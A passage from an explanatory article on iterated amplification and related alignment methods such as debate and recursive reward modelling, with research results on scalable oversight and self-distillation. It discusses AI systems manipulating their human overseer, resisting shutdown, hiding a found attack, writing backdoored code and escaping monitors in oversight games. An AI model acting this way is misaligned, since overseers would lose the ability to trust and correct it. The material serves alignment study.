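| Start | True of a perfect copy of H, but too much for a weak model to learn | Plausible if H behaves as a helpful assistant | Easy, since a weak model pursues little of anything |
| Amplification | Small errors in the values persist and guide larger decisions | Copies may notice and correct small errors | Fails if harmless copies together carry out a harmful search |
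| Distillation | The new model must learn the values almost exactly | The new model must learn to defer and to be open | The new model must not acquire a harmful aim of its own |
| Strength | The overseer must be able to tell right values from nearly right ones | The overseer must recognise attempts to mislead or disempower people | The overseer must recognise harmful aims |

Wei Dai, replying to Armstrong, regretted that Cotra's account doesn't mention corrigibility, which he considers central to how the scheme should achieve alignment. An AI with slightly wrong values has a motive to manipulate H into accepting them, or to stop people from switching it off. Intuitively, errors in learning corrigibility would have to be much larger before an AI did either. Dai added that this advantage could be illusory, and that H has to be corrigible in the first place. If H is a religious fanatic who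 puts his own values ahead of the user's, the models will learn to do the same.

Christiano hopes that corrigible systems' tendency to correct themselves will deal with the distortion that occurs when well-meaning assistants delegate to one another through a hundred layers. An assistant that is cautious about whether it has understood will ask, so the misunderstanding doesn't grow. If it turned out that corrigibility couldn't be learned safely or didn't correct itself, he would be far more pessimistic about the approach.

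Nobody can measure corrigibility perfectly, partly because it depends on the motive behind an action. If training could measure it perfectly and penalise every departure from it, the idea that corrigibility corrects itself would be convincing. As it is, an AI that is mistaken about what helpfulness requires may also be mistaken about which changes would make it more helpful.

*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a narrower definition of corrigibility that would be easier to check. Under this definition, a corrigible goal lets people make changes through designated channels, and the paper presents a way to build a corrigible version of nearly any goal without reducing performance. A model with such a goal would accept a correction, but someone would have to notice that it needed one. Christiano's broader definition includes helping people notice when a correction is needed, and his induction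 relies on that help.

### Aligned parts and harmful wholes

A group of aligned agents is not always itself aligned, so the amplification premise doesn't follow immediately from the alignment of each agent. Suppose someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know why this matters, does it by counting every view three times, even though neither group wants to mislead anyone.

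Yudkowsky argues that an agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands. He illustrates this with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for manipulating written symbols. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, though the person inside doesn't. If someone uses the room to order from a restaurant, the inside person's taste in food has no effect on the order.

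Yudkowsky applied this to a system Christiano had described to him, in which people who each live for one day route messages to one another and none has any idea of the overall picture. Suppose such a bureaucracy designs an advanced optimisation method. Even if its members were thoroughly moral and free to depart from their instructions, they couldn't tell whether the method was serving good or evil, because they wouldn't understand it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted Christiano to name a narrower assumption that was true and would support the conclusion.

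Christiano replied that he thinks systems become misaligned because of "specific optimization pressures". He therefore wants to start with weak agents that aren't doing any harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that increase capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He said this argument doesn't assume that good parts make a good whole, but he agreed that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation together, in which case the method would have achieved nothing.

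This reply replaces the amplification premise with a more defensible one:

If A[n] isn't optimising for anything harmful, and the way the team works doesn't introduce any harmful optimisation, then Amplify(H, A[n]) isn't optimising for anything harmful either.

Most of the argument now depends on the middle condition. Yudkowsky's bureaucracy might violate it, for example by searching for whatever earns its members' approval, which he expects would end in manipulating them. A later critic objected that there is always pressure towards misalignment, as there is whenever one person works for another. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove this pressure but had not claimed to have done so. He said it could come from people in the system deliberately optimising to stay competitive, from patterns of behaviour that spread well crowding out others, or from a person sometimes starting to pursue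 a harmful aim. He believed there were plausible ways to deal with all of these, but he was still struggling with them.

### Aligned at what, and with how much power?

Armstrong raises an objection that would apply even if A[n] were a single agent with no parts. He argues that almost every AI is aligned only within certain limits. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. In one of his thought experiments, an agent that moves boxes is aligned as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead.

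Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the policies it can choose among. Armstrong accepts that a procedure could probably guarantee this:

If A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] using P[n].

But A[n+1] is meant to do more than A[n], so people need it to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1]. Suppose a model starts by using one watt of electricity and uses ten times as much in each round. Nobody has a reason to object for several rounds, but after ten increases the model uses ten gigawatts, even though its attitude to electricity has never changed.

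Christiano later confirmed to Armstrong that by "aligned" he meant more than behaving well at the system's current level of capability. An aligned system must also judge a more capable successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the next one. This requirement repairs the induction but makes the first step much harder, because H must produce a first model that will judge well at every later level. Armstrong expected that any such property would either fail to pass from one model to the next, already contain a complete account of human values, or be too narrow to make a powerful AI friendly. He thought it less likely that a property would be passed on and lead to a good result in only one or two rounds.

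The same problem affects subtasks. Armstrong asks whether an AI driving someone to an important meeting may run over a pigeon. Perhaps it may in a city with too many pigeons, but not if the bird is the last male of its species. A copy of A[n] can't know whether its work is harmless unless it has the whole context or complete instructions about every trade-off. Giving every copy the context would undo the division of labour, and Armstrong considers writing complete instructions as hard as building a fully friendly AI. Under the corrigible reading, a copy could ask when it is unsure, but asking helps only if it recognises that the pigeon might matter.

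### How manipulation could arise inside the system

Armstrong also describes H as a king who depends entirely on ministers. H can't understand a large problem unaided, so some copies of A[n] summarise the facts and others predict the results of each policy. They can lead H to almost any decision through their choice of words, even if everything they tell H is true. A shared bias has the same effect even if the copies don't conspire. Since people's preferences are often vague or contradictory, Armstrong suspects that every possible summary may change what H wants.

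Christiano didn't see why inconsistent values in particular were a problem for corrigibility, and thought there had probably been a misunderstanding. A corrigible system can help H without first settling what H ultimately wants. But it still has to decide what to tell H, so Armstrong's point about summaries applies to corrigibility as well as to values.

Selection could make matters worse. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one of them offers a plan H likes. Distillation then trains a model to produce plans that H accepts quickly. Here is an invented example. One plan in 100 is manipulative, H accepts 90 per cent of manipulative plans and 30 per cent of honest ones, and each new model proposes both kinds in the proportions that H accepted in the previous round. The odds of a manipulative plan then triple every round:

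| Rounds completed | Share of proposed plans that are manipulative |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

This can happen even if no copy wants to manipulate H. Checking for corrupted copies creates a similar pressure, because it favours copies that look uncorrupted. Armstrong also imagines a well-meaning H who distrusts whoever will hold the role at higher levels. This H uses the copies to find phrases that will influence those people, and distillation then produces a model that is good at manipulation.

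Armstrong thought each of these examples could be patched, but that nobody should rely on a strategy of patching holes until no more appear. He was fairly optimistic that someone would find a principled way to prevent manipulative agents from arising inside the system. He was much more worried about working out what people really want, and he didn't expect a method that never addresses that problem to solve it as a side effect.

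He could imagine a limited success in which people use a moderately amplified system, such as Amplify(H, A[10]), to help solve that problem, and then build a friendly AI some other way. A commenter working with Ought said this was one of the main uses Ought's founder had in mind. The commenter also thought that dividing work into understandable tasks would let people inspect the system and find where a decision went wrong, though distillation would make this harder.

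### Why not copy the property directly?

If distillation can preserve C, the earlier rounds may look unnecessary, as Langlois pointed out in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*. He argued that if the process ends in a model A[*] that is aligned with H, then A[*] must contain H's values at least implicitly. Every earlier model must contain them too, because the later models have no other source for them, so every distillation step must have preserved them. He asked why we shouldn't instead distil H's values directly and train a powerful agent to act on them, which would involve fewer approximations.

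One reply was that the early models don't need to contain H's values. Under low-bandwidth oversight, A[1] couldn't learn those values but would learn corrigibility, and a later model would become able to learn values from its user. Langlois answered that his argument works just as well with "corrigibility" in place of "values".

The better reply is that distillation starts with a powerful system that has C and produces a faster one that also has C. H has C but isn't powerful enough to oversee a highly capable learner, so distilling directly from H would break the condition under which distillation is supposed to work. Amplification supplies the stronger overseer. According to the same reply, anyone who found a way to train the capable model without a stronger overseer could skip amplification and go straight to the goal.

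Langlois's other doubt, about how H would use the copies, remains. H may be tempted to use them for a simple search, asking what each action would lead to and how good that would be. This fails wherever H misjudges an outcome. H would need careful rules to avoid it, and Langlois didn't believe these would be any easier to specify than rules for an ordinary computer program. He expected iterated amplification to produce modest gains in capability with a small loss of alignment, and the loss to grow with the gains.

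### How small failures add up

An induction in mathematics can run for any number of steps because each step is certain. The steps here are only probable. If each round has the same probability p of losing C, and a lost C never comes back, then the chance of losing it within N rounds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance of failure per round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
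| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.99% |

To keep the total risk over 100 rounds below 1 per cent, developers would need to keep the risk per round, p, to about one in 10,000. They could hardly confirm that by watching the process run, because even if p were 1 per cent, ten rounds in a row would go well about 90 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that the rounds are independent and equally risky, but neither assumption is safe. Every round uses the same H and much the same training method, so a single blind spot may affect all of them. In the extreme case, either every round fails or none does, so a 1 per cent risk per round is also a 1 per cent risk overall, however many rounds there are.

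Risk could also rise from round to round as the models become more capable or inherit small faults. If the first round has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure and that chance doubles each round, the chance of at least one failure in ten rounds is about 72 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if it stayed constant.

If corrigibility works as Christiano hopes, later rounds can repair earlier damage, which is a third kind of dependence. Suppose each round has a 1 per cent chance of damaging C if it is intact and a 20 per cent chance of restoring it if it is damaged. Over many rounds, the probability that the current model lacks C levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5 per cent. Without repair, it would approach 100 per cent. But a manipulative model may prevent the repair, and a catastrophe before the repair would be permanent.

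Taking smaller steps doesn't necessarily help. It narrows the gap in ability between one model and the next, which should make each round safer, but it also adds rounds in which something can go wrong.

### Overseeing a stronger model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this trade-off. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to prevent something and a Houdini tries to get away with it. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

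p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_H and E_G are the two ratings. They then estimated how these ratings change with a model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

To extend the results to several rounds, they assumed that a Houdini which fails to beat its Guard becomes the trusted Guard for the next, stronger Houdini. The whole chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every time. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage between equals, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both roles. Their formula then gives:

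| Number of steps | Guard's chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best. With more steps, each contest becomes only slightly safer, because the Guard loses one time in eleven even against an equal opponent. If the game favours Houdinis instead, a single step is best.

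Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates for the games they tested, when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard and each game uses its best number of steps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
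| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Backdoor Code is also worrying, because Houdinis benefited more from general ability than Guards did, so extra steps stop being useful for very capable Houdinis. However, the stronger models were only more likely to write backdoors that worked, not better at disguising them.

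These estimates show how well the distillation premise might hold if the strength premise were false. The Guard is weaker than the model it oversees and has no team of copies, whereas Christiano wants the overseer to be stronger. By the same formula, an overseer rated 400 points above its opponent in the game wins 91 per cent of contests but wins ten in a row only 39 per cent of the time. To win ten in a row with 99 per cent probability, it would need a lead of about 1,200 points.

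The Houdinis tried to defeat oversight in every game because the researchers told them to, so these results aren't estimates of how often a real training round would fail. Christiano hopes the training won't produce such opponents at all. Engels and colleagues also measured only single games, and they note that dependence between steps in real training could make errors build up or fade.

### Whether traits grow when models learn from models

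C can also disappear through gradual drift. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or superstitious optimism, and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They call an increase in a trait "amplification", which is unrelated to Christiano's use of the word.

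When each new model started from the same original model and learned by imitation, traits mostly stayed constant or faded. When models were trained on free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also rare when they were trained on answers to questions, and small changes in the setup could prevent it. Superstitious optimism increased when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. With more data, an emotional, mystical style persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Where traits did grow under imitation, the models usually became less coherent, and one eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

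The result was different with preference training, in which the model learned in each cycle to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. If the model also kept its predecessor's parameters, traits grew reliably and could become extreme while the answers still looked fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

This evidence concerns only the distillation premise, because Roe and colleagues repeated A[n+1] = Distill(A[n]) with no team, no H and no rise in ability. The fading of traits under imitation is reassuring when the traits are unwanted. But the induction requires a good trait to survive, and the same process could also wear away corrigibility. The persistence over 20 cycles suggests that enough data may prevent this, at least for a conspicuous writing style.

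The results under preference training are relevant to approval-based distillation, where an overseer that consistently favours some flaw would push every new model towards it. Starting each model afresh might limit this effect, but each model would then have to relearn useful skills. The experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait and models from only two families, so they can't establish how large-scale training would behave.

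### Judging work that has no answer key

The strength premise is hardest to satisfy when nobody can easily check an answer, as in AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

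In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Every other model was close to chance. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring only 48 per cent at its lowest effort, but none of the other four models tested at several effort levels improved consistently.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, accuracy rose by 17 points.

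A single model that can't recognise good research isn't yet a strong enough overseer for a model that produces it. A team might do better, but this experiment didn't include one. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models could recognise a deliberately harmful proposal, an ability closer to what the induction requires than research taste is. A commenter on *TASTE* thought neither the people nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little text and couldn't search the web.

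The human scores also show a difficulty with H. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on only 53 per cent of comparisons, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when they were strongly confident and had discussed the comparisons, and rose further when the pairs were selected for large score gaps. On questions like these, the result of the whole process could depend heavily on who H is and whether H talks to anyone first.

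Developers can avoid some of this where they have a good measure of success. In another study from August 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on failures such as deception and sycophancy, partly because public benchmarks already measure them. It contrasted these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Iterated amplification is for hard-to-supervise problems, so success on the measurable ones provides little evidence about the strength premise.

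### What the method claims to achieve

If all four premises held, the last model would have C. How good that would be depends on what Christiano claims for the method, which is less than many of his critics assume. His long-term goal is to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. In 2018 he was looking for counterparts to two kinds of reinforcement learning, including the kind AlphaZero uses, because he expected powerful AI to take those forms soon and thought they were especially hard to align.

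According to Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Christiano claims that the method can build an agent as capable as some known unaligned machine-learning algorithm. Saunders lists five things that Christiano does not claim: that the agent can solve every problem a person can, that it will never take a catastrophic action, that it will always understand its user's commands and values, that it can safely design successors or improve itself, and that it will be more capable than an unaligned competitor.

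An AI can misunderstand H and still be intent-aligned, because intent alignment concerns what the AI is trying to do. This answers part of Armstrong's criticism, since a method meant only to produce an AI that tries to help doesn't have to produce a complete theory of human values. It doesn't answer his point about summaries, because an AI that manipulates H without meaning to could meet the definition and still leave H with little real control.

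The disclaimer about successors is consistent with the induction, even though every model in the induction helps to train the next. Those models work within a procedure that people designed, with an overseer that is supposed to be stronger than the learner. An AI that builds a successor on its own may have no such overseer, and the four premises don't cover that case.

The need to match an unaligned algorithm also limits how much the safety measures can slow the method down. Yudkowsky worried that checking many untrusted models against one another would make it a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this would be unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method. More checking in each round could reduce the chance of failure, but too much would make the method far slower than an unaligned system doing the same work.

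## Which training methods count as iterated amplification

In Christiano's widest definition of iterated amplification, an amplification procedure makes an agent more capable, and a distillation procedure uses the resulting expert to train an efficient agent. Each procedure's output becomes the other's input. The definition doesn't require a person, a tree of subquestions or a particular training method. It also doesn't require the result to be aligned, although Christiano hopes that the right pair of procedures would make it so.

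AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration both count as iterated amplification in the wide sense. Christiano has cited them as a reason to expect this kind of training to spread even if nobody reads his work. In 2018, however, Christiano and colleagues described the lack of an external objective as the key difference between their method and expert iteration. So a method can count in the wide sense without having the feature that the 2018 paper presented as new.

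### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, people give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns by reinforcement to behave in ways the model scores highly. This fails when people can't judge the outcome, for example because it is too technical or its effects take too long to appear. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes using agents trained on easier tasks as assistants. The user trains the first agent, A[1], without help, and each agent A[n] then helps the user evaluate the work of the next agent, A[n+1].

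Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the spelling and comment on the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, including many who couldn't write a novel. The user can train the assistants by judging their outputs, which are much shorter than a novel.

The paper calls this an instance of iterated amplification. Christiano agrees, although he understands that its inventors developed it mostly independently. Amplify(H, A[n]) supplies the feedback, and Distill fits a reward model to that feedback and trains A[n+1] to maximise the reward. The method least resembles iterated amplification when A[n] and A[n+1] do different jobs. In the 2018 experiments, one model answered both questions and subquestions, so any progress also improved the help available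 in the next round. But training an agent to write better novels doesn't improve a separate agent that summarises plots, unless the two share parameters, which the paper allows.

The user also breaks up a different task in recursive reward modelling than in imitation learning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask for the population, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long people store them. A model that imitates the expert's reasoning learns to work through these questions. Under recursive reward modelling, the agent can reach its estimate by any method, and the user breaks up only the job of judging it. According to the paper, imitated reasoning will probably be easier to interpret and trust, but it may be too weak to compete economically. Which method does better depends partly on how much easier it is to evaluate a result than to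 produce one.

An analogy with logic shows what the assistants add. In plain reward modelling, the agent proposes some x and the user checks whether it has a property φ, which is like establishing

∃x φ(x).

With one assistant, the user can tackle claims of the form

∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

For instance, the agent writes a program x that should survive every attack, and the assistant looks for an attack y that breaks it. If the assistant's best attack fails, the user has some evidence that the program is secure. Each further level of assistance adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all". The analogy assumes that the assistant is trying to find the best attack. If it found a working attack and hid it, the user would see the same apparent evidence of security.

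The user's breakdown of the evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel copies an existing book, the agent may learn to plagiarise. The paper suggests that one agent could list things to check while another looks for omissions. It leaves open whether the assistants' mistakes grow from level to level. Much as Christiano does, the paper argues by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned if those mistakes stay bounded and reward modelling produces aligned agents.

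Hubinger points out two possible advantages of these agents. Unlike the people in HCH, they can come up with ideas that no person would have had. They can also learn strategies whose benefits appear only after many steps, which models trained to maximise short-term approval can't. Both abilities could also be dangerous. If the agents in the tree each want a different final result, they might compete to control the result, which would hurt both safety and performance. Hubinger finds it hard to say what this tree would do, so his reasons for trusting HCH don't apply to it.

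### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training a model to argue against a copy of itself. The copies take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which copy was more truthful and useful. Christiano doesn't count this as iterated amplification, at least on its face. The debaters improve by competing for the judge's verdict, with no separate step in which a slow team produces something for a fast model to learn.

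Iterated amplification and debate are similar when distillation uses reinforcement learning and H asks subquestions to compare the model's answers. The main remaining difference is that in amplification the model answers each subquestion as though it were the main question, while in debate it answers in a way that supports the side it is defending.

Debate has an advantage in choosing which subquestions to train on. If every question has ten subquestions and the tree is five levels deep, there are 100,000 questions at the bottom. Training that follows random branches has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching any particular one on each attempt, so it may never find a mistake at that level. A debater who knows about the mistake can lead the judge to it in five steps. Christiano has said this was his main argument for debate in 2015.

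Wei Dai suggested another advantage of having the overseer judge attempts rather than demonstrate the task. To design a strong encryption system, people have to try to break each candidate. A judge only needs to recognise a successful attack, whereas an overseer who demonstrates the task seems to need to know how to find one. Christiano replied that the overseer can get the same effect by decomposition. The overseer asks two copies for an attack, generates a third attempt at random and keeps the best of the three. Repeated over many rounds, this does much the same as reinforcement learning, with roughly the same amount of computation. Christiano would prefer a different decomposition, because this one brings back the danger of searching for whatever the evaluator likes.

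Irving and Christiano both considered debate nearly equivalent to iterated amplification, meaning that probably either both would work or neither would, partly because both need people to be able to break hard questions into small pieces. But one could still fail without the other. For example, people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, and a debater can exploit this by choosing which points to contest. The two methods also differ in theoretical power. According to Hubinger, debaters who can question earlier versions of each other can convince a judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. For recursive reward modelling, he cites only NP, whose solutions are quick to check. He adds that the gap may mean little for real models, which are never arbitrarily strong.

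The first experiment tested the game but not the training, because the players chose their moves by tree search and did no learning. In OpenAI's game with handwritten digits, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels. Irving and colleagues then had an honest player and a liar take turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of games if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent otherwise. These results show that honesty can be the better strategy in this game, but not that a model would learn to be honest.

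*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters and found that this made judges more accurate. Among earlier studies with human debaters, one found that debate didn't make judges more accurate, while a later one, using questions from the same reading-comprehension collection, found that it did. None of these studies directly tests whether repeated distillation preserves alignment, so success in debate would support iterated amplification only to the extent that the two methods share assumptions.

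### Proposals, hypotheses and ideals

In 2019, Issa Rice asked for a minimal set of features that would distinguish the recursive approaches to alignment from one another. One respondent objected that some of the items on Rice's list weren't approaches, because nobody could build them or because they didn't involve training an AI.

HCH is a theoretical ideal that would need infinite computation. People can try factored cognition, which Ought studied, without any machine learning. The reply described it as the hypothesis that a tree of people passing messages can solve arbitrary tasks. Christiano uses the term for the mechanisms that split up the reasoning, which could serve as an amplification step. It is not a training loop in either sense. The reply also defined a related but less familiar idea, factored evaluation, in which the tree of people produces a reward for some other system's work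 instead of doing the work itself.

| | What people or models break up | What trains the model | Where a person takes part | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, 2018 version | The question | Answers to copy | Choosing subquestions and combining subanswers | One model, in a single call |
| Recursive reward modelling | The evaluation of a result | A reward learned from assisted feedback | Judging results at every level | The last agent, without its assistants |
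| Debate | The disagreement over an answer | The judge's verdict | Judging the finished debate | A debater's answer, with or without the debate |
| Factored cognition | The question | Nothing | Every piece of the work | The whole team, each time |
| HCH | The question | Nothing | Every position in the tree, as an ideal copy | Nothing, since nobody can build it |

The columns also affect how much human feedback is needed. Rice noted that a debate needs one human verdict, while factored evaluation seems to need human feedback at every point in the tree. For a question with 30 subquestions, that would be 31 judgements instead of one. Training can reduce both numbers by using a model to predict what the person would do, as H′ did in 2018.

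The exchange also showed how easily the wide and narrow senses are confused. The respondent had classed iterated amplification as learning to perform a task and recursive reward modelling as learning from rewards. Rice objected that iterated amplification could do either, and that recursive reward modelling was supposed to be an instance of it. The respondent explained that the classification covered only the imitation-based version, which most introductions describe. Recursive reward modelling is an alternative to iterated amplification in that narrow sense, but a kind of it in Christiano's wide sense.

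### Language models that learn from their own improved answers

Many developers now have a language model work on a problem for longer than usual and then train the model on the result. Some call this iterated amplification or cite Christiano's work, although their methods differ a good deal.

Deep Cogito announced five models under the name IDA in April 2025, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The company started from existing Llama and Qwen models. Its amplification step uses extra computation for techniques such as written-out reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. Its distillation step then trains the model on the results. The company reported that its 70B model outperformed Llama 3.3 70B and the larger Llama 4 Scout on most standard benchmarks. It didn't report results for the same models trained on the same data without this loop, so we can't tell from the scores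 how much the loop contributed.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) introduced four more models, including one with 671 billion parameters. The company trained that model with a signal on its reasoning as well as its final answer, to discourage the reasoning from wandering. The company reports that the model matched a recent version of DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning chains 60 per cent shorter, and that training all eight models cost less than $3.5 million. Distillation is supposed to shorten reasoning, but the responses of Yin and colleagues' largest model became nearly five times as long. Cogito's next version, v2.1, averaged 4,894 tokens per benchmark question, compared with 9,178 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *The best open weight LLM from a US company*.

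Deep Cogito calls IDA an alignment strategy that is "not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". By overseers it means larger teacher models and the people who write training data, whom a student model can't easily surpass. Christiano also wants to get past the limits of an unaided person, but by strengthening the overseer in every round, because the safety of the training depends on the overseer. Deep Cogito says it uses the method in all domains, including those where nobody can verify the answers, but it doesn't say how it determines in those domains whether a longer thinking process has led to a better answer. Outsiders can't easily find out. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose, found no training code, no source for the fine-tuning data and no peer-reviewed paper for v2.1.

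SAGE-32B's training relies on a separate, stronger teacher. In *SAGE-32B*, Jha, Paudel and colleagues (2026) train a Qwen model to use software tools by having it attempt tasks in a simulated environment. Successful attempts become training examples. When an attempt fails, the teacher, a DeepSeek model, criticises it and writes a corrected version, which the student learns to prefer. A later stage rewards the student when its code runs and gives the intended output.

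Jha and colleagues call this "distillation and amplification" and compare it to the supervision in the 2018 paper. But the teacher doesn't contain the student and doesn't improve when the student does. Without the teacher, the procedure could still select successful attempts but couldn't repair failed ones. The procedure is mostly ordinary distillation applied to the student's own mistakes, and has the limit that Deep Cogito says IDA removes. The environment also provides an outside check by determining whether an attempt succeeded.

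| Model | Command-line tasks | Database tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 41.2% | 58.9% |
| SAGE-32B without the distillation loop | 48.0% | 65.4% |
| SAGE-32B without its error-checking component | 51.5% | 72.1% |
| Full SAGE-32B | 64.2% | 78.0% |

Jha and colleagues don't specify whether the second row keeps the error-checking component or removes both. If it keeps the component, the loop adds 16.2 and 12.6 points. If it removes both, the loop adds only 3.5 and 6.7 points. The training also lowered the model's single-attempt score on mathematics problems from 82.3 to 78.9 per cent. The model's safety behaviour comes from other sources, mainly a separate stage that penalises compliance with dangerous requests. The model will still carry out commands that its environment permits, so much of the responsibility for safety lies with whoever sets up that environment.

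Among these examples, the method in *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to Christiano's loop, and it uses neither a teacher nor a person. Wu, Wang and colleagues amplify a model by showing it its previous solution to a problem and asking it to solve the problem again. They repeat this ten times, showing the model only its most recent solution each time. For distillation, they show these solutions to the original model and train the current model to match the original model's next-token predictions. The improved model then produces the solutions for the next update. They use correct answers only to measure the results, not in training.

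| Qwen3 model | One attempt, untrained | One attempt, trained | Eleven attempts in a row, untrained | Eleven attempts in a row, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 34.8% | 42.0% | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| 4B | 55.8% | 61.9% | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 8B | 60.1% | 64.2% | 66.3% | 72.2% |

(The figures are average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems.)

Amplification works before any training, since the untrained models do better after eleven attempts than after one. Distillation then moves part of this gain into the first attempt, about 72 per cent for the 4B model and 66 per cent for the 8B model. After distillation, the smallest model does better on its first attempt than it previously did on its eleventh. Amplifying the trained models improves them again. Most of these results come from training on the test problems, though without the answers. When Wu and colleagues trained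 the 4B model on one set of problems and tested it on three others, its accuracy rose by only 2.4 to 3.1 points.

Their theory also shows where such a loop stops. Suppose each new attempt corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. If a is the current accuracy, the next attempt's accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

which settles at f / (f + b). For the 4B model on two of the sets, f was 3.84 per cent and b was 1.96 per cent, which gives a limit of about 66 per cent. In the idealised version of the training, nine updates make the first attempt as good as the original model's tenth, and further updates bring it closer to the original model's limit. This is the counterpart of Christiano's fixed point Ω, with the model's own habits of revision in place of H.

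On problems where the model spoils answers more often than it corrects them, the same loop makes it worse. If it corrected 2 per cent of its wrong answers (f) and spoiled 4 per cent of its right ones (b) in each round, accuracy would settle at 33 per cent, whatever its starting accuracy. Training can change these rates somewhat. On six problems where the 4B model's most common answer was wrong, its share of correct answers rose from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent, but the procedure itself provides no way to identify those problems.

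| | What amplifies | What training distils | Overseer | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Cogito | Longer reasoning, several samples and answer checking | The improved answers and, in the 671B model, the reasoning | Not disclosed | Unclear where nobody can verify answers |
| Jha and colleagues | A teacher's criticism and corrections | Successful and corrected attempts | A DeepSeek model | Whether the task succeeds and the code runs |
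| Wu and colleagues | Solving again with the last solution in view | Predictions made after seeing those solutions | The original model | None during training |

Like the 2018 method, Wu and colleagues' method has no external objective. The 2018 method took its standard from how H split questions and combined answers, while Wu and colleagues' loop uses whatever the model tends to settle on when it reconsiders. This may work well in mathematics, where a second look often exposes an error. But it offers no obvious way for a user's wishes to influence the training, except through what the model had already learned.

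### What the wide definition is good for

A shared framework lets researchers compare results from methods that look unrelated. Whether errors accumulate is an open question for both recursive reward modelling and the 2018 loop, and Christiano hoped that work on either would inform the other. The language-model experiments can already be compared in this way, since both found that it helped to feed the output of distillation back into the next round. Yin and colleagues found that accuracy improved much more when the teacher was updated as the student improved. Wu and colleagues kept the teacher fixed but updated the solutions it saw. On one competition set, their 4B model reached 83.3 per cent after eleven attempts, against 74.4 per cent when the solutions always came from the original model.

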